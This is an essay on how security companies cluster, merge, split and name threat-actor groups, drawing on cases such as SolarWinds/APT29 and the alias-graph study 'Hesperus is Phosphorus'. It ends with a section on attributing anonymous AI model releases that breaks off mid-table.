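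Analysts look at the same kinds of evidence throughout, but they need more detail at each level:

| Evidence | Activity cluster | Temporary threat group | Named threat actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working methods | Same malware family, exploit technique or control servers | Particular tools, commands and settings, and how they change over time | A distinct set of methods that separates the actor from others |
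| Servers and files | Shared IP addresses, domains or hashes | Registration patterns, unusual server settings, similar code structure | Consistent use of the same infrastructure, ideally by this actor alone |
| Victims | Same industry, region or profile | The technology or data that connects the victims | Known objectives and typical targets |
| Timing | Events close together | Links to political or industry events | Sustained activity over several campaigns |

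Analysts can probably fill in the adversary feature without knowing anyone's legal name. Unit 42 tracks actors' slips, such as a developer's handle in a file or typing mistakes in commands, and an analyst can learn something from these about the person who made them.

*It's All in the Name* gives a hypothetical example of a promotion. Intruders break into several American medical facilities through the same vulnerabilities, move through the networks in the same way and use the same control servers. Analysts can't tell what the intruders want, so they open CL-UNK-0042. Later they find that it shares phishing and control infrastructure with another cluster, CL-STA-0073, and that the attackers use some of the same custom malware in both. Unit 42 combines the two as TGR-STA-0051. The attacks on the medical facilities now carry the tag for a state, so if the merger were a mistake, analysts could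 also be wrong about the motive.

The six months are a guideline. A major incident can produce enough good evidence for analysts to promote a cluster early, and if evidence stays scarce they keep watching for longer. The wait should filter out coincidences, but it won't separate two long-lived actors who buy from the same supplier, because their tools may look just as alike after six months. Requiring infrastructure that only one actor uses is better protection. Unit 42 still leaves its analysts and the board to decide whether a set of methods is distinct enough.

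### Temporary labels at other companies

Microsoft gives a new or unknown cluster the word Storm and a four-digit number, such as Storm-0257. Before April 2023 it used the prefix DEV. Microsoft (2023) says that its analysts replace the number with a full name once they have high confidence about the actor's origin or identity. Before doing so, they aim to learn about the actor's infrastructure, tools, victims and motive. They may instead merge a Storm cluster into an existing actor, or combine several into a new one. Some Storm names may last indefinitely. Microsoft has one temporary stage and Unit 42 has two, so a defender can't tell from a Storm number alone whether analysts have seen a handful of related attacks or have studied a group for years.

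At Mandiant, an UNC group can become an APT or a FIN group. The company has also used provisional names that begin with TEMP, such as TEMP.Hermit for a North Korean group, and these can last a long time too. Google, which now owns Mandiant, still had TEMP.Hermit on its list when it began replacing the APT, FIN and TEMP labels with two-word names in July 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) keeps UNC for clusters in the early stages of investigation. A few UNC groups received full names in the change, including UNC1069, which Google links to North Korea.

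The companies also differ in how readily they open a cluster. Recorded Future, another threat-intelligence company, creates a temporary group only when its analysts can adequately fill in at least two of the Diamond Model's four features. Mandiant opens an UNC group whenever it can't confidently tie new activity to an existing group. Mandiant could therefore open a group for an intrusion that Recorded Future would not, so the number of groups each company tracks is a poor measure of how much activity it has seen.

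Mandiant's analysts sometimes open a second cluster even when they can see how two sets of events are connected. In the first half of 2025, callers whom Mandiant tracks as UNC6040 tricked companies' employees into giving up their passwords and authorising a fake version of a business application, then stole the companies' data. Victims later received demands for money under the name ShinyHunters. Because so much time had passed since the thefts, Google's analysts put the demands in a separate cluster, UNC6240. Keeping two clusters lets the analysts wait to decide whether the thieves made the demands themselves or sold or gave the data to somebody else.

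### Recording a link without merging

Two clusters can stay separate while analysts record how likely they are to belong together. Google Threat Intelligence's *Suspected Attribution* defines three labels for the link between a piece of activity and a known group. "Mandiant Confirmed" requires full confidence. "Mandiant Suspected" covers high and moderate confidence, and is usually based on several overlaps backed by good information. "Possible Association" means low confidence, perhaps because analysts found only one overlap or only generic methods in common. Customers can choose to see only confirmed activity or include the weaker links.

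High confidence is therefore not enough to merge two clusters. In a report on North Korean hackers who posed as recruiters, Mandiant suspected with high confidence that UNC2970 was the same actor as UNC577, its numbered cluster for TEMP.Hermit, but still kept the two separate. Analysts do not use "high confidence" to mean certainty. CrowdStrike (2024) defines a high-confidence judgement as one that rests on good information from several sources but still has a small chance of being wrong.

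Suspected links can also build on each other. In September 2025, extortionists who said they belonged to Cl0p, a known extortion brand, told companies that they had stolen documents from their Oracle business software. Mandiant attributed the activity to a "suspected FIN11" cluster, partly because the attackers used a downloader resembling malware from a large data-theft campaign in late 2024. But Mandiant had attributed that campaign to another suspected FIN11 cluster, so this evidence is only as strong as the earlier link. There was other evidence too. The extortionists used Cl0p's site for leaking stolen data, and they exploited a new flaw in widely used business software and sent demands weeks later, as FIN11 typically does. An analyst who saw only the word "suspected" could easily count the two campaigns as independent evidence for each other.

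### UNC2452 and APT29

The SolarWinds break-in shows how long a merger can take when the intruder is careful. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims*, published on 13 December 2020, introduced the actor as UNC2452. It described the infected software updates and the malware in detail but did not name a sponsor or link the actor to a known group.

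Defenders could act on the report at once. FireEye published signatures for detecting the malware, and it had also found a way to identify the attackers' servers. To blend in, the attackers gave these servers the same names as machines inside the victim's network, but the names appeared in certificates that anyone could find by scanning the internet. A company could search the scan data for its own machine names and check its remote-access logs for the matching IP addresses.

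Linking the actor to an earlier group was harder. The attackers often used separate infrastructure for each intrusion, so the servers used against one victim might not lead analysts to other intrusions. Teardrop, a tool they used to load other malware, shared no code with anything analysts had seen before. Recorded Future (2020) listed 25 techniques and 14 sub-techniques used by UNC2452 and compared them with those of other groups, including APT29 and APT41, but did not aim for a firm attribution.

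DomainTools considered both APT29 and Turla, another Russian espionage group. The poisoned updates fit Turla, which was known for complex and stealthy operations. But the intruders' behaviour once inside, including their heavy use of stolen passwords and a customised version of Cobalt Strike, looked more like APT29's. At that point, the US government had publicly called the intrusion only "likely" Russian, and the case for the SVR was based on leaks and private conversations.

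According to MITRE ATT&CK's *SolarWinds Compromise*, the US and UK governments publicly attributed the compromise to the SVR in April 2021, in statements that referred to APT29. The White House fact sheet discussed in *US Government's attribution for the SolarWinds hack* (2021) is dated 15 April, four months after FireEye's report.

Mandiant still did not merge the cluster. In December 2021, a year after the discovery, *Suspected Russian Activity Targeting Government and Business Entities Around the Globe* (Jenkins, Hawley and colleagues, 2021) still called the actors "suspected" Russians. By then Mandiant had found two more clusters, UNC3004 and UNC2652. It tracked all three separately, although it told reporters that the two new clusters were linked to UNC2452, according to Urgent Communications' *Russian actors behind SolarWinds attack hit global businesses, governments*.

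Mandiant says it merged UNC2652 and another cluster into APT29 in April 2022, and the note about UNC2452 that it added to its original report is dated May 2022. The merger came about a year after the governments' attribution and at least 16 months after the first report.

The delay was partly deliberate. Collier and Ronis (2023), in *Navigating the Trade-Offs of Cyber Attribution*, explain that Mandiant checks such links against its own data, which can take a long time. *UNC2452 attacks traced back to Russian espionage group* (Security Solutions Media, 2022) reports that the merger followed an extensive comparison of the two groups based on first-hand data, and that Mandiant's conclusion matched the US government's. The agreement gives some support to both conclusions, but less than if Mandiant had published first, because its analysts had known the government's answer for a year by the time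 they decided.

The late merger probably did defenders little harm, since they had the signatures from the first day. Before then, anyone who wanted to use APT29's long history to guess what UNC2452 might do next had to decide for themselves how much to trust the link.

### Bookworm and Stately Taurus

Unit 42 took a decade to finish linking the Bookworm malware to Stately Taurus, but its analysts did not spend most of that time weighing evidence. In 2015, Unit 42 published one article about the malware and another about attackers who had used it against the Thai government. Neither mentioned an activity cluster, because the company did not yet have its framework.

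The public learned of a link in 2023, eight years after the first reports, and analysts spent the next two years confirming it under a stricter procedure. They could make the connection only because the old hashes and server records were still available for comparison. If Unit 42 had attributed the attack on Thailand to a convenient known group in 2015, its analysts would first have had to notice and undo that mistake.

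Stately Taurus already had a name when Unit 42 made the link, so the link added to a known actor rather than promoting a new cluster stage by stage. The case is a good example of how an old record can become useful, but it doesn't show how long a promotion normally takes.

### How CrowdStrike separated two actors

CrowdStrike made the opposite mistake, attributing two actors' work to one cluster. In October 2021 it published an account of intrusions at telecommunications companies and assigned them to LightBasin, a cluster that had targeted the industry since at least 2016. On 19 November 2024 it announced that some of the activity belonged to a separate actor, which it called Liminal Panda. CrowdStrike said its analysts had confused the two because several actors had been active on one "highly contested compromised network".

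An extensive review of the intrusions revealed the error, though CrowdStrike has not pointed to one decisive clue. It published a separate list of tools for each actor, and the lists do not overlap. Liminal Panda's list includes PingPong, a backdoor that opens a connection when it receives a specially made network message, and SIGTRANslator, which can send and receive data over the protocols that carry telephone signalling. CrowdStrike continued to attribute Slapstick and SteelCorgi to LightBasin.

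CrowdStrike also rewrote its original article, now titled *LIMINAL PANDA* (2021). The original described break-ins at 13 or more telecommunications companies since at least 2019, and the new version attributes them to Liminal Panda. CrowdStrike says its technical analysis of the malware still stands, so a defender who had used the original to search for infected servers would have been looking for the right files.

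Conclusions about the actor were less reliable. SIGTRANslator contains the key "wuxianpinggu507", which is Chinese in Roman letters and probably means "wireless evaluation 507". Under the old grouping, the key would have been evidence about LightBasin. But Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on adversaries, says in Cyber Daily's *Liminal Panda and China's headstart on vulnerabilities with CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers* that LightBasin is not from China. CrowdStrike links Liminal Panda to China, but with low confidence, because other actors could have left each of the clues.

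This kind of mistake could easily happen again. Mandiant found more than one group in 29% of the victim networks it investigated in 2020, up from 15% in 2019. Unit 42's rules allow analysts to treat events as related when they affect the same organisation or happen within a short time. Two unconnected intruders in one network can meet both conditions. That may be acceptable for an activity cluster, because the analysts haven't yet claimed that there is only one actor, but promoting the cluster requires evidence beyond a shared victim and close timing.

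### How high to set the bar

Collier and Ronis write that if a company demands too much evidence before it merges clusters, its customers "will struggle to tackle key threats in a timely fashion". They may treat one actor as three and fail to use what they learned about it in one place to stop it in another. If the company demands too little, it will combine different actors and give customers a misleading picture of them, as happened with "Winnti". Collier and Ronis blame that confusion on dubious clustering, inconsistent methods and poor collaboration between companies.

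UNC3524 shows the risk of merging clusters just because their techniques overlap. This espionage group, which Mandiant has observed since December 2019, shares some techniques with APT28 and others with APT29, according to Malpedia's *UNC3524*. Merging it with both would put APT28 and APT29 in one cluster, although APT28 is thought to work for the GRU and APT29 for the SVR. An analyst who merged it with only one would have little basis for choosing which. Keeping UNC3524 separate avoids both mistakes, but risks a false split if it is part of either group.

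A simple calculation shows how the bar depends on the costs of the two mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that two clusters are the work of one actor, *M* the cost of a false merge and *S* the cost of a false split. Merging has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *M*, and keeping the clusters apart has an expected cost of *p* × *S*. Merging is the cheaper choice when

*p* > *M* / (*M* + *S*).

If a false merge is four times as harmful as a false split, the analyst should merge only if *p* is above 0.8. A defender who just wants more indicators to search for might waste an afternoon following a wrong link, but missing a real one could leave an intruder in the network. If a false split is three times as harmful as a false merge for this defender, *p* only has to be above 0.25. In practice nobody can measure these harms precisely, and analysts rarely have an exact probability. But people who use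 the same report for different purposes can reasonably want different thresholds, and they can use Google's labels to choose their own.

The harm from a false split also depends on what the company does while it waits. FireEye published UNC2452's methods and signatures in December 2020, so defenders could look for the intruder without knowing that it was APT29. This made a false split much less harmful, which means a smaller *S* in the formula and a higher threshold for merging. A false merge would have been especially harmful, since it could have led people to blame the wrong Russian agency for one of the most serious espionage operations in years. Mandiant therefore had good reason to publish early and wait to merge. A company that kept its unmerged clusters private would have a weaker case for waiting, because its customers would have neither the warning nor the link to a known group.

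## Naming a cluster and matching names across companies

An analyst who creates a new cluster has to name it, and other companies will probably give the same activity different names. Some names are just numbers, while others include a word for a country or motive that may turn out to be wrong. Readers have to work out which names refer to the same attackers, usually without seeing the evidence behind any of them.

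### Numbers and two-word names

MITRE gives every group in its ATT&CK catalogue a number, such as G0007 for APT28. The number doesn't indicate who the hackers are, so MITRE can revise its description of a group without renaming it. But numbers are easy to mix up, and confusing APT28 with APT29 means confusing Russia's military intelligence agency with its foreign intelligence service.

CrowdStrike has used two-word names since 2011. Its article defending the practice, *Naming Names*, explains that the first word identifies the group and often comes from an older name or from the group's targets or methods. The second word is an animal that stands for a country or a motive. Operator Panda, for example, is a Chinese state group that targets telecommunications companies. Microsoft used to name groups after chemical elements, such as Strontium for APT28, but only 118 elements are known. In April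 2023 it switched to weather terms, and Strontium became Forest Blizzard.

| Origin or motive | CrowdStrike | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Bear | Blizzard | Relic |
| China | Panda | Typhoon | Castle |
| Iran | Kitten | Sandstorm | Ion |
| North Korea | Chollima | Sleet | Neptune |
| Crime for money | Spider | Tempest | Comet |

Google adopted its scheme on 24 July 2026, partly because it had two sets of names for hackers. When it bought Mandiant in 2022, its own Threat Analysis Group already used different names from Mandiant's. Mandiant's APT28, for example, was the Threat Analysis Group's FROZENLAKE, and both teams now call the hackers Lake Relic. Google Threat Intelligence Group also argues that a number gives defenders none of the context they need to act quickly, and that tracking threats "shouldn't be an exercise in memorization". Where possible, Google takes the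 first word from a name already in public use, as in Sandworm Relic and Turla Relic. Otherwise, a random generator picks the word to avoid analysts' biases, and the analysts then vet it.

Google started with several dozen of the most active groups and has published 36 of the new names. The new names are easier to interpret than numbers, at least for readers who know that Relic means Russia. Readers of older reports still need the old names, so Google is keeping them searchable. CyberScoop's *Google’s solution to hacker name confusion?* (2026) calls the scheme "yet another naming system" for security teams to keep straight.

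### When the attribution changes

Google's announcement does not cover what happens to a name if analysts change their minds about the country. According to CyberScoop, a two-part name can change as the attribution improves, so Google would presumably replace the second word or issue a new name. People would then have to update every alias list that contained the old name, and old reports would still name the wrong country.

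CrowdStrike presents flexibility as a strength of its names, but a name still fits after a change in attribution only if the country stays the same. Cozy Bear could keep its name when opinion moved from the FSB to the SVR, because both agencies are Russian. If the hackers had turned out to be Chinese, "Bear" would have been wrong.

The second word also can't show how sure the analysts are. CrowdStrike links Liminal Panda to China with low confidence, but readers can't tell that from the name. The second word can't show two motives either. MITRE describes APT41 as a Chinese state espionage group that also hacks for money, but Google's new name for it, Spire Castle, indicates only the link to China.

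Researchers may misjudge a group's motive even when it looks obvious. Microsoft calls one Chinese group Cinnamon Tempest, and "Tempest" marks it as a criminal group that wants money. The group does use ransomware, but each variant is short-lived, and some of its other malware is of a kind that researchers attribute to state-sponsored groups. Based on this and the group's choice of victims, MITRE thinks the group may be after trade secrets or intelligence instead. If so, Microsoft will have to rename the group or keep a misleading name.

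Microsoft's temporary labels avoid the problem because they don't include a country. Microsoft's public table of threat actors lists "China" as the origin of Storm-2603 in a separate column, so Microsoft could correct that entry without changing the label. Permanent names would work the same way if companies accepted names that were somewhat harder to remember.

### The dispute over glamorous names

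Another criticism of names like Fancy Bear is that they confuse the public and make dangerous people sound glamorous. Just Security's *Call Them What They Are* makes this argument in response to the joint list of names that Microsoft and CrowdStrike announced in June 2025. In 2016, for example, newspapers used the name "Fancy Bear" for the Russian intelligence officers who had hacked the Democratic National Committee. The article also accuses companies of using the names as branding, since a memorable name reminds people which company coined it. It suggests naming the country where the attribution is clear, and using unflattering names like Weak Weasel or Doofus Dingo if the names have to be memorable.

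One of its examples is a pair of Chinese groups with similar names, Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon. Salt Typhoon gathered intelligence from American telecommunications companies, while Volt Typhoon positioned itself to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis, so defenders have to respond to them very differently. This is a fair criticism of Microsoft's names, but it also counts against naming the country, because "China" would not distinguish the groups at all.

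The article makes a better point about the 2025 cyberattacks on British retailers. A headline in The Times announced that "Scattered Spider and DragonForce" had united against Marks & Spencer. At the time, nobody knew whether the attackers were Scattered Spider, or even whether they were the same people who had hacked casinos in Las Vegas. A name like "Scattered Spider" makes a loose set of suspects sound like a gang with a fixed membership.

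CrowdStrike had answered part of the complaint in *Naming Names*, which came out before the Just Security article. Codenames let a company publish what it knows before anyone has identified the attacker. They also distinguish groups that work for the same agency, such as the several that CrowdStrike links to China's Ministry of State Security. Officials with classified information can use them to discuss a group with a victim who has none. When CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, testified to a US Senate committee about SolarWinds in February 2021, he called the intruders StellarParticle, the company's name for the cluster. He didn't blame Russia, because CrowdStrike does not adopt another organisation's attribution without verifying it independently.

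These are good reasons to have codenames, but a dull name would serve an analyst just as well. *Naming Names* does not address the charge that codenames glamorize hackers, but the Just Security article supports that charge only with examples and gives no evidence that the names have changed what the public thinks of hackers. Journalists can solve much of the problem by writing "Russian military intelligence" first and the codename second, though they can't do this for a cluster with no known sponsor.

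### The names of APT28

The public lists from MITRE, Microsoft and Malpedia show how many names one group can have. The table below lists the main names for APT28. TT Malware Log, a Japanese researcher's personal notes, matches several of the older names to the companies that use them.

| Name | Who uses it | Equated with APT28 by MITRE | By Microsoft | By Malpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fancy Bear | CrowdStrike | Yes | Yes | Yes |
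| Forest Blizzard, formerly Strontium | Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lake Relic, formerly FROZENLAKE | Google | Yes, as FROZENLAKE | No | Yes |
| Sednit | ESET | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pawn Storm | Trend Micro | Yes | Yes, as Operation Pawn Storm | Yes |
| Sofacy | Several companies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Iron Twilight | Secureworks, now part of Sophos | Yes | No | Yes |
| Group 74 | Cisco Talos | Yes | No | Yes |
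| BlueDelta | Recorded Future | No | No | Yes |
| Fighting Ursa | Unit 42 | No | No | Yes |
| Grizzly Steppe | US government, for an operation | No | No | Yes |

MITRE lists 15 other names for APT28 and Microsoft lists 12. Malpedia lists 38, though some are repeats, such as "Tsar Team" and "TsarTeam". Google can be certain that APT28 is Lake Relic because it controls both names. Most of the other matches rest on someone comparing two organisations' work, and the lists don't show how close that comparison was.

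The companies seem to mean roughly the same hackers. Sophos' *IRON TWILIGHT*, a profile of the group, blames it for the 2016 break-in at the Democratic National Committee and links it to the GRU with high confidence, both of which fit APT28. But Sophos says the group has been active since at least 2009, Malpedia since about 2007 and MITRE since at least 2004. These dates don't strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that the organisations have not put the same files in the group. FireEye, for example, chose not to include the malware from 2004.

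### Why two names rarely cover the same activity

Companies draw the borders of a group in different places mainly because they see different victims. One company may see a single actor where another sees two or none. A firm with software on its customers' computers may link two intrusions through evidence that, as CrowdStrike points out, a firewall company never receives. *Hesperus is Phosphorus* adds that attacks are short-lived, so a company that had no sensors on the right machines at the time can't check a competitor's findings later.

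Suppose one team breaks into six banks and six ministries, and a second team, which buys malware from the same supplier, breaks into two more ministries. A security company that works for banks would build a cluster of six intrusions. One that works for governments might build a cluster of eight that includes both teams' work. When the two companies compare the malware they found, they see a match and announce that their names refer to the same actor. But the clusters have no intrusions in common, and a quarter of the intrusions in the government cluster are the second team's.

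Joint operations also make it hard to separate one group from another. MITRE attributes APT28 to the GRU's Unit 26165, but notes that Unit 74455, which it tracks separately as Sandworm Team, helped with some of APT28's operations. A company that had seen only those operations might reasonably treat the two units as one actor.

Some names also cover only part of what another name covers. MITRE treats Andariel, a North Korean group, as a subset of the Lazarus Group, but notes that some researchers use "Lazarus Group" for all North Korean state hacking. Those researchers could correctly attribute an attack on a bank to Lazarus, but a reader who thought Lazarus and Andariel were synonyms would blame Andariel.

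### Three ways to match names

MITRE used to call the other names on each group's page "aliases" and now calls them "associated groups". It compiles them from public reports and warns that they are not exact matches. Several companies have linked APT42, an Iranian group, to another that MITRE calls Magic Hound, but MITRE keeps the two separate because they appear to be distinct despite overlaps in behaviour and software, and because the company that first described them tracks them separately. MITRE also notes that the Chinese groups APT30 and Naikon share some characteristics but do not seem to be exact matches. Google's new names for these two, Isthmus Castle and Naikon Castle, also keep them separate.

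Even careful lists differ on which names refer to the same group. According to MITRE, some analysts treat APT19 and Deep Panda as one group, but public information doesn't settle whether they are. Microsoft lists both names under Checkered Typhoon. Its analysts may have private evidence, but a reader of its table alone wouldn't know the match was in doubt.

Volunteers and research institutes maintain broader lists, such as Malpedia and the collection of MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat information. These lists can be more complete than the official ones. For example, Malpedia already has Lake Relic as a name for APT28. But their editors mostly have to judge from published reports whether two companies are describing the same hackers.

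Microsoft and CrowdStrike tried to do better by having their analysts compare findings. When they announced the project in June 2025, CrowdStrike reported that the two companies had matched more than 80 threat actors. They published only a sample at first, which Security Boulevard's *Microsoft, CrowdStrike Partner to Bring Clarity to Threat Actor Identities* (2025) put at more than 60 groups. Neither company wanted to impose a single naming standard. Microsoft promised in *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* that Google and Unit 42 would contribute, and CrowdStrike planned a small working group to keep the list up to date.

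Public progress since then looks modest. Microsoft has added CrowdStrike's names to its table, where they appear in about 80 rows. In the summer of 2026, CyberScoop still described Google and Unit 42 as having signed on to contribute. It reported no new total, and neither founder seems to have published one. Google's post about its new names promises to preserve other companies' aliases but does not mention the project. Google's renaming has also left the other companies with several dozen entries to update.

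Some entries in the table are already useful. One matches Microsoft's Pepper Typhoon to CrowdStrike's Liminal Panda and to CL-STA-0969, a cluster that Unit 42 labelled without naming an actor. A defender who has read only Unit 42's report can use this entry to find what CrowdStrike has published about Liminal Panda's tools.

But many of the matches are not one to one. Seven of CrowdStrike's names appear in more than one row, and together they account for 18 of the roughly 80 matches. Labyrinth Chollima, a North Korean actor, is matched with Citrine Sleet, Diamond Sleet, Jade Sleet and Moonstone Sleet. Imperial Kitten, an Iranian actor, matches three of Microsoft's actors. Microsoft evidently separates activity that CrowdStrike combines, and the table doesn't show whether each Sleet actor is part of Labyrinth Chollima or only overlaps with it. Anyone who took every match to mean "the same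 actor" would merge four actors that Microsoft deliberately tracks separately. The analysts who made the matches presumably understand these differences, but outsiders can't see the private data they used.

### Combining the public lists

*Hesperus is Phosphorus*, a paper by three researchers at a university in Madrid, combined as many public lists as they could find to measure the confusion. The title refers to the ancient Greek names for the evening star and the morning star, used before people realised that both were Venus. The researchers drew on 15 sources with 13,371 threat reports, from which they extracted 3,287 names, 17 organisations' naming schemes and eight lists of aliases.

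They first cleaned up the names, which contained misspellings like "Kimsuki" for "Kimsuky" and variants like "The Gorgon Group" and "Gorgon Group". Next they tried to assign each name to the organisation that had coined it, but couldn't for 1,980 of them, or 60%. Finally they drew a graph in which every name is a point, and a line joins two names if any of the eight lists gives one as an alias of the other. They also recorded how many lists supported each line. Names connected directly or through other names form an alias cluster, which should correspond to one actor.

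This produced 977 alias clusters. 62% contain a single name, 90% contain no more than four, and 2% have 15 or more. The largest has 514 names, nearly a sixth of all the names, and includes many groups linked to China, such as APT41 and Deep Panda. So the confusion is severe for a few famous actors, while most others have hardly any aliases. That may be partly because nobody has noticed when two obscure names refer to the same hackers.

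The number of names per actor also grew unevenly. Between 2000 and 2025, the typical actor went from one name to fewer than three. A few picked up 10 to 20 names between 2012 and 2018, and later more than 30.

The number of names in an alias cluster rises almost in a straight line with the number of reports about it (a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect line) and with the number of companies that have written about it (0.88). This may be partly because each company that studies a famous group adds a name. False links would also produce some of this correlation, because the researchers counted the reports and companies for all the names in a cluster together. When a false link joins two actors, the combined cluster has both more names and more reports.

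The same caution applies to their estimate of what defenders could gain by combining profiles. In the most extreme case, Malpedia linked four names to six malware families, but those names belonged to an alias cluster of 81 names and 321 families. The researchers calculate that an analyst who looked up the whole cluster would find 53.5 times as many families. Some of that would be a real gain, but one actor is unlikely to have used 321 malware families, so the analyst would probably be getting several other actors' tools as well.

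Yin, Yan and colleagues (2025) relied more on human review in *APT-ClaritySet*. To label a collection of malware files consistently, they gathered 1,553 names and aliases from more than 200 sources and estimated that these referred to about 960 actors. Their system accepts a new name automatically if its spelling is at least 95% similar to one on record, and refers it to an analyst if the similarity is between 80% and 95%. The analyst's review is necessary because different actors can have very similar names. "APT28" and "APT29" share four characters out of five, which makes them 80% similar, and "Salt Typhoon" and "Volt Typhoon" are about 83% similar.

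Three experienced analysts then checked a sample of the matches, concentrating on doubtful ones. Their agreement scored 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Their review led to changes in about 5% of cases. The high agreement shows that the procedure is consistent, but three people who read the same public reports could all make the same mistake.

Of 401 records with inconsistent names, the system brought only 45, or 11%, under a standard name. By the researchers' count, though, 9,367 of the 25,923 files in their final collection are now grouped under standard names. When sources gave conflicting labels for identical files, Yin and colleagues kept the majority label only if agreement was strong, which for two competing labels means about 89% of the votes. Otherwise they marked the file "unknown". This rule is sensible if the votes are independent, but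 ten websites that copy one company's label would outvote a single analyst who had examined the file.

### How one false alias joins two actors

The graph in *Hesperus is Phosphorus* treats two names as the same actor if the first is an alias of a second name and that second name is an alias of the third. This assumption often fails. It is valid for true synonyms, but if each name only "overlaps with" the next, the first and third may refer to different actors.

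The researchers found a clear example in APT28, APT29 and Grizzly Steppe, the US government's name for an operation in which both groups took part. The government's joint report of December 2016 described the groups as two different actors. But if a list records Grizzly Steppe as another name for each group, it implies that APT28 and APT29 are the same actor.

Only one source, MISP, had listed Grizzly Steppe as an alias of APT29, but that was enough to put the names of APT28 and APT29 in one alias cluster. Mandiant, which coined both labels, has never called them the same group. Malpedia lists Grizzly Steppe as a name for APT28, so anyone who combined its entry with MISP's would repeat the mistake.

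A false link does more damage when the groups have many names. If one actor has *m* names and another has *n*, wrongly linking them creates *m* × *n* false pairs. MITRE's page for APT28 has 16 names, including APT28 itself, and its page for APT29 has 15. Linking the two would create 240 false pairs, such as Fancy Bear with Midnight Blizzard. An analyst who looked up any of these names would get the habits, tools and past victims of two rival agencies.

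The largest alias cluster contains a much bigger example. One part has 114 names, including the North Korean groups Lazarus and Andariel. The other part has 400 names, including the Chinese groups. Only a Secureworks profile connects the two parts, by listing "Dark Seoul" as an alias of a group it calls Bronze Edison. Together, the 514 names imply 131,841 pairs of aliases (514 × 513 ÷ 2). Removing that one link eliminates 45,600 of those pairs, or about 35%. *Hesperus is Phosphorus* doesn't call the link wrong, because outsiders usually can't check whether two names belong to the same actor. But Lazarus and APT41 work for different countries, so at least one link on the path between them can't mean "is the same actor as".

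Two unrelated attacks can also have the same name. DarkHotel and APT37 each carried out an attack that researchers called Operation Daybreak, one in December 2015 and the other in March 2016. A Thai government agency's encyclopedia of hacking groups warns on both groups' pages that these were different operations. One of the eight alias lists keeps the name but omits the warning, so the graph joined the two groups.

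A computer can find links like these fairly easily, because removing one splits the alias cluster in two. An analyst could start with those that appear in only one list. Not all of them will be mistakes, since a newly coined name may also have only one link until other lists add it. This method will also miss some mistakes. For example, many lists connect many groups to "Winnti", the name of a shared tool, so removing any one link doesn't split that part of the graph.

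Companies also make names harder to match when they rename their own clusters. The graph connects UNC2630, TEMP.Bottle and APT5, which are all Mandiant names, and Google has since added Basalt Castle. Google needs to keep the older names because they are often the only way to connect an early report and its indicators to what analysts learned later.

### Whether everyone could use one name

Just Security's article calls for a single public naming system that no company owns. It rejects the industry's claim that this is impractical, pointing out that NATO has standard names for foreign aircraft and missiles and that doctors have an international system of codes for diseases. The article argues that only the will is missing, and suggests that governments could encourage a standard through public contracts, threat-sharing programmes and the terms of cyber insurance.

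*Hesperus is Phosphorus* explains why hackers are harder to name than stars. A star catalogue gives each object's position, so an astronomer can point a telescope at it and find the same object in another catalogue, whatever its name. Nobody can go back and observe an intrusion that happened last year on a private network. The same difference weakens the comparison with aircraft and diseases. Allied officers can look at the same photographs of a bomber, and a second doctor can examine the same patient. Security companies would have to exchange private data about their customers to be sure they were naming the same thing. Many have commercial reasons not to, and some countries' national-security laws forbid it.

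The researchers think companies might agree on rules for forming names. MISP has already proposed some, partly to stop people using one name for both a group and its tools. But the researchers doubt that companies will adopt a common standard until they can share more of their data. Antivirus companies had a similar problem with malware names and agreed on a convention in the early 1990s. More than 30 years later, matching those names still requires special software.

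Governments could help with the best-known actors. Just Security's article recommends that they publish confirmed attributions faster, under plain names, before a company's own name for the actor catches on. CrowdStrike has proposed that, for the most serious threats, organisations periodically assess the evidence together, much as American intelligence agencies do for a National Intelligence Estimate. Just Security's article reports that such proposals have won little support. Even a successful one would cover only a few actors.

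## Gathering and weighing evidence about an anonymous model

An analyst can learn much more about an anonymous release that anyone can download than about one that runs only on somebody else's computers.

Many stealth models appear on OpenRouter, a platform that passes users' requests to models run by many companies. An analyst who uses one there can read its answers, measure its speed and see which settings it accepts. The platform also reports each request's length in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process and companies charge for. OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha*, the listing for a stealth model released in August 2026, says that a single provider hosts the model and has chosen to remain anonymous. But the analyst can't see what happens between the request and the answer, where the provider may put hidden instructions before the user's text or swap in another model under the same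 name.

When a model can be downloaded, the analyst has its weights, the numbers it learned in training and uses to calculate its answers. The files usually include the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. The analyst can run the model without hidden instructions, choose every setting and compare the weights with those of reference models. The hosting site also shows which account uploaded the files, the date and the licence. However, the analyst doesn't run the model on the developer's servers, so there may be no trace of them.

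### Five claims about two models

People who say that an anonymous model is "really" a known one may mean any of five things:

1. The two are the same model, with identical weights.
2. They share a base model.
3. They share a tokenizer.
4. They run on the same serving software, the programs that receive requests and return answers.
5. They come from the same developer.

Copies of one model share a base and nearly always a tokenizer, but a tokenizer may be all that two models have in common. Showing that two models share a tokenizer or a base, or even that they are copies of one model, doesn't establish that they come from the same developer, since a stranger can upload a copy of somebody else's model.

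The company Writer sells Palmyra X5 as its own model, but its answers closely match those of Qwen3 235B, an openly available model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) compared the one-word answers of 165 models on a scale where 0 means identical patterns of answers and 1 means nothing in common. Palmyra X5 and Qwen3 235B were 0.141 apart, about the same as the typical difference between two halves of a single model's answers, 0.140. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) found the same match with different questions. These results suggest that the two models share a base, though Parikh warns that similar answers don't prove it. Writer has not named a base for Palmyra X5, but it built the successor, Palmyra x6, on GLM-5.2 from Z.ai, another Chinese company.

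If Writer had released both models anonymously, an analyst who assumed that a shared base meant a shared developer might have attributed X5 to Alibaba and x6 to Z.ai, making two false merges and one false split.

### Sorting the evidence

The Diamond Model sorts what analysts know about an intrusion into four categories: adversary, capability, infrastructure and victim. For an anonymous release, the developer takes the place of the adversary and the AI model takes the place of the capability. The last two columns below are rough judgements, because few of the listed features have published frequencies or costs.

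| Diamond feature | Evidence | Claim it mainly supports | How widely developers share it | Cost of changing or faking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
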